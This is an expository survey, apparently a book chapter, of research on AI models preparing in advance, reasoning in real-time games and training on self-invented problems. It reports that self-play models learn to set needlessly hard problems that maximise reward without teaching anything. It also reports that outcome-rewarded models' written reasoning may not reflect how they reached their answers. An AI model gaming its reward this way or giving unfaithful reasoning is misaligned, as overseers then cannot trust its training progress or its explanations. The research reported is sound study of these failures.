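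Lin and colleagues tested models that were strong in early 2025 on 60 AIME problems and 7,500 school word problems. They told the models to draw any conclusions that might help and to predict how the problem might continue. The models could rewrite their notes up to ten times. When the question came, they received the notes in place of the original context and had much less room to reason.

The main comparison was with the same models seeing the context and question together for the first time. In a second comparison, a model without notes gave several answers, and the problem counted as solved if any was right. This scoring is generous, since a real user wouldn't know which answer to pick. In a third, the model saw only the context and had to guess both the question and its answer. It did much worse, so the questions couldn't easily be guessed from the context.

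With notes, the models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after the question. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the AIME. The notes also generally beat the generous comparison at the same number of tokens. However, OpenAI's o1 gained little. On the school problems, the models did slightly better without notes when they could reason at length after the question. Lin and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant parts of the notes distracted the models. Five sets of notes written in parallel generally worked better than ten.

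They found the same pattern in a small test on 33 changes to two open-source programs. Exploring the code beforehand reduced the tokens an agent needed by up to about a third, but agents with a large token allowance did better without it. The test scored only whether the agent edited the right files, so it doesn't show whether the changes worked. On this evidence, preparation is mostly useful when time will be short, which is the case that matters for just-in-time deduction.

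### Ten questions about one box of toys

Preparation uses tokens too, so a model can answer faster and still use more tokens in total. The total falls only if the model reuses the preparation for several questions.

Another context from Lin and colleagues lists the toys Sofia gets out for her brother. She has 33 blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and animals together, 12 crayons, 9 pages of 13 stickers each and 28 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. The original question is how many balls were in the tube. There are 76 action figures and 117 stickers, which makes 271 items without the balls, so the tube held 49.

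Lin and colleagues used a model to write more questions about the same toys, such as how many action figures there are and how many items Sofia had before she added the tube. Notes that contain 76 and 271 already give both answers. Another question, how many stuffed animals would be left if she gave away 3, takes one more step.

The researchers counted each token written after the question as ten times as expensive as one written before it, because fast service costs more. With ten questions per context, preparation cut the average cost of a question by a factor of up to 2.5. Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer takes 200 tokens without notes and 40 with them, and that the notes take 4,000. If a token written before the question costs one unit, each question costs 2,000 units without notes. With notes, a single question costs 4,400 units, but ten questions cost 800 each. Preparing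 notes lowers the total cost once there are at least three questions.

As with compilation, a deadline can make the notes worth having even for one question. The figure of ten is a choice, and if fast tokens cost only twice as much, the notes would have to serve more questions to recover their cost.

### How predictable the question was

Lin and colleagues expected preparation to help most when the question was easy to foresee. They used another language model to calculate how probable each question's wording was, given its context, and sorted the school problems into five groups by this score. The advantage of preparation grew as the questions became more predictable.

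The most predictable question in one set follows a context about a field of grapes that Yusuf can harvest every 12 months. The question is how many grapes he can harvest in two years. The least predictable is about Isabella and Pavel, who have 199 minutes to walk to a shop and take 90 minutes to walk to the library, the park and the mall. The question is how long they have left if they already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee. The model can't include the coffee in its notes because only the question mentions it. But it can work out in advance that they would otherwise have 109 minutes left, so it only has to subtract 48 once the question arrives.

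The trend is hard to interpret because the predictable questions were also far simpler, as Lin and colleagues note. Preparation may have helped with those partly because the notes were more likely to contain all of a short calculation.

*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) points out that showing the value of predicting what comes next requires comparing it with preparation that would be useful whatever came next. Lin and colleagues mainly compared preparation with no preparation at all. In the counter game, the rule about remainders follows from the context and would help with most questions about the game, so a model could benefit from its notes without having predicted anything.

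*IdleSpec* (2026) tested the method where the next input is much harder to predict. Its agents search the web, open files and run code, and must wait for the results. The researchers gave them 165 general tasks and 50 questions that need several searches, and compared the average percentage of correct answers for three ways of using the wait.

| Model | Wait idly | Sleep-time compute | Draft plans |
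|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2 | 29.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 50.1 | 55.6 |

Sleep-time compute made almost no difference to two of the models and made the third worse. The researchers think the model was misled by errors in notes it had written for results it only assumed it would get. This limits how far Lin and colleagues' result extends, although the experiment wasn't a repeat of theirs, since an agent waiting for a search result doesn't yet have the text it needs to reason about.

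In the last column's method, the agent drafts plans while it waits for the search result, some assuming the search will succeed and others assuming it will fail. When the result arrives, the agent may use the plans or ignore them. Dudley prepared in a similar way when he took a knife in case he couldn't untie the knot. Qwen3.5-4B answered 65.3% of the search questions correctly when the plans were optional. When it had to follow them, it scored 57.3%, the same as with no plans.

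Preparation has worked better when the model already has the text. *Panini* (2026) describes a system that turns documents into a network of questions and answers before anyone asks about them. It had the best average score across six tests, and its answering model read 2 to 30 times fewer tokens than its competitors. It also became better at declining to answer when the documents lacked the evidence. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a model makes several passes over a text and stores the results in some of its adjustable weights before it loses access to the text. More passes improved its later reasoning about the text, mostly on artificial tasks.

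### Games that don't wait

A contract stays the same while a model prepares for questions about it. Wen and colleagues instead tested models in three games that continue while the model thinks. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of moving cars. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner that follows its own script.

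They counted time in tokens so the results wouldn't depend on the computer's speed. Each game moves forward one step whenever the model has written a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the snake keeps going in the same direction and the cook stands still.

The quick agent used a model that answers without long reasoning and chose an action at every step. The slow agent used a reasoning model that planned several moves at once, however many steps the planning took. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both models. The slow model kept reasoning, and towards the end of each step the quick model read the latest game state and whatever the slow one had written so far, then acted. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score seen.

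| Tokens per step | Quick | Slow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In one game of Snake, the quick agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The slow agent had worked out that the apple was a trap, but it was reasoning about a board that was already two steps old. The combined agent could apply that conclusion to the current board. With 4,000 tokens per step, though, the quick agent was slightly better at Snake than the combined agent.

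Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison using wall-clock time, and the combined agent again came first in all three games. They allowed six minutes per step, which is much slower than Snake is normally played.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, used much tighter limits, from 400 tokens per step down to 50. They trained a small model in games that kept running, and showed it each new state while it was still reasoning. Training began at 1,600 tokens per step, and the games gradually sped up. They then tested the model on a task that wasn't in its training, in which a frog must cross a road and come back. These are the results at 50 tokens per step.

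| How the model trained | Won | Made a wrong move | Acted too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Running game that speeds up | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The first model reasoned well but never finished in time. The second answered within its 50 tokens, but these were often too few to find a safe move. The third had learned when to stop reasoning. Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker with the same small model, and it earned on average only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks in two games. Its fixed division between thinking and acting doesn't adapt to the situation, though the limits in these tests were far tighter than the ones it was designed for.

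The training needs a game that the researchers can slow down, and they point out that the physical world can't be slowed down. An agent that practises on invented problems could set its own pace.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found a more direct use for slow reasoning. They tested two models on six types of game: GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, and a fast model called Jev, which took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

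They then had GPT-6.1-sol coach Jev between games. It studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote short rules, such as letting go of the jump button before jumping again. Jev tried the draft rules at full speed so that GPT-6.1-sol could revise them. A revision replaced the old rules only if it raised Jev's score on separate games. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.19 on new games and had improved in all six types.

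Practice was essential in one round of coaching. Rules based only on Jev's failures left its average score at 13.08, slightly below where it started, but with trials by both models it reached 19.35. Even with the trials, the second set of rules for the game Mario lowered Jev's score in the separate games, so the researchers kept the first set. This is the clearest example so far of an agent preparing a general strategy by slow reasoning and then using it under time pressure, though two agents shared the work and a score of 24 is still low.

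### Problems a model sets itself

People supplied the games in those experiments. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model invented its own practice problems, as the defender of logic had proposed in 2019. This resembles AlphaZero's self-play, but chess has fixed rules, whereas this model could write any short computer program.

The model proposes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different outputs when it runs them twice. The model then practises on three kinds of problem:

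- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The computer checks every answer, so nobody has to supply a correct one. The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − s, or 0 if it never solves it. For example, the reward is 0.75 for a problem it solves in 2 of 8 attempts.

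Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written competition maths and programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of code improved from 23.9% to 39.1% in maths and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 human-written problems. Models trained on human-written programming problems improved in maths by only 0.65 points on average, so practice on self-made problems seems to have carried over unusually well. Larger models also gained more.

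Deduction alone produced half of the gain in a general version of the model. Practising only on predicting outputs raised its average score from 39.8% to 43.3%, and practising on all three kinds of problem raised it to 46.8%. However, the developer's instruction-trained version of that model, which had ordinary training instead, scored 46.7%.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones quicker to reach. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of attempts before training and 50% after. Given 200 attempts, the original model would have a 98% chance of solving it at least once, so one could say that the training added no new ability. Zhao and colleagues scored one answer per problem, so their results can't show which view is right.

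The reward gives some support to both sides. The model can learn only from problems that it already solves at least occasionally. But once it has mastered those, it may begin to solve slightly harder ones, and after many such steps it could solve problems much harder than any it could solve at first. The dispute matters less for an agent with a deadline, because it may have time for only one attempt and no way to check 200.

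More recent work casts doubt on whether the improvement continues. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that these methods eventually stop working because the model learns to set needlessly complicated problems that teach it nothing. This is unsurprising, because the formula gives the highest reward to problems the model can only just solve, regardless of why they are hard. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes another failure, in which the problems look varied but keep exercising the same skills. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) concludes that once a model has learned what it can from its own problems, further training mostly teaches it to imitate itself.

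An agent that practises on invented problems also needs a reliable way to reject bad ones. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied the task of predicting a program's output and found that without a filter on proposed problems, training collapsed and didn't recover, whatever the reward. The same happened in an artificial language with only 15 operations, so the cause wasn't peculiar to ordinary code.

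### Right answers from bad reasoning

Predicting the output is the only one of the three kinds of problem that is purely deduction. The program and the input determine the answer, and the trained models worked towards it by stepping through the code and writing down intermediate results. They mostly looked for inputs by guessing and checking. In one example, the model tried several lists of numbers and used deduction to check them. By luck, it found one that worked, which wasn't the list in the original problem. When a model writes a program from examples, passing further tests doesn't prove that the program is right.

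A model can reach the same answer by guessing or by proof. In the counter game, it might list the losing stacks up to 12, notice a pattern and guess, correctly, that it continues. To prove that it continues, the model has to show that every move from a remainder of 0 or 2 leads to a remainder of 1, 3 or 4, and that from any of those the opponent can get back to 0 or 2. A test that scores only the number 809 gives full marks for either the guess or the proof.

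*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) looked for this problem in models trained with rewards for correct answers. It cut off the written reasoning at different points to see how much the answer depended on it, and asked a second model whether the reasoning clearly led to the answer. Rewarding correct answers wasn't enough to ensure that the answer depended on the reasoning or that the reasoning clearly led to it. So even when such a model is usually right, its written reasoning may not be how it reached the answer, and a reader can't treat that reasoning as a proof.

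This matters more for reasoning done in advance, because the model may later use its conclusions without checking them. Lin and colleagues asked the model for both "logical conclusions and potential hypotheses", so its notes could mix deductions with guesses. The model was told not to recompute anything in its notes at the lowest reasoning setting, but had to recompute any number before using it at the highest. Skipping this step saves time, but a wrong guess in the notes can then reach the answer unchecked.

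*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* gives the example of an automated interviewer that prepares its next question while a person is still talking. The person says they use an AI model for customer reports, and the interviewer guesses that organising the data is the hard part. The person then adds that the data was already organised. If the interviewer still asks how much time the model saved on cleaning the data, the question sounds relevant but rests on a false guess. An interviewer that had recorded which plans depended on the guess could drop those plans and keep what it knew about the reports, much as Livingstone kept track of the assumptions behind each contradiction.
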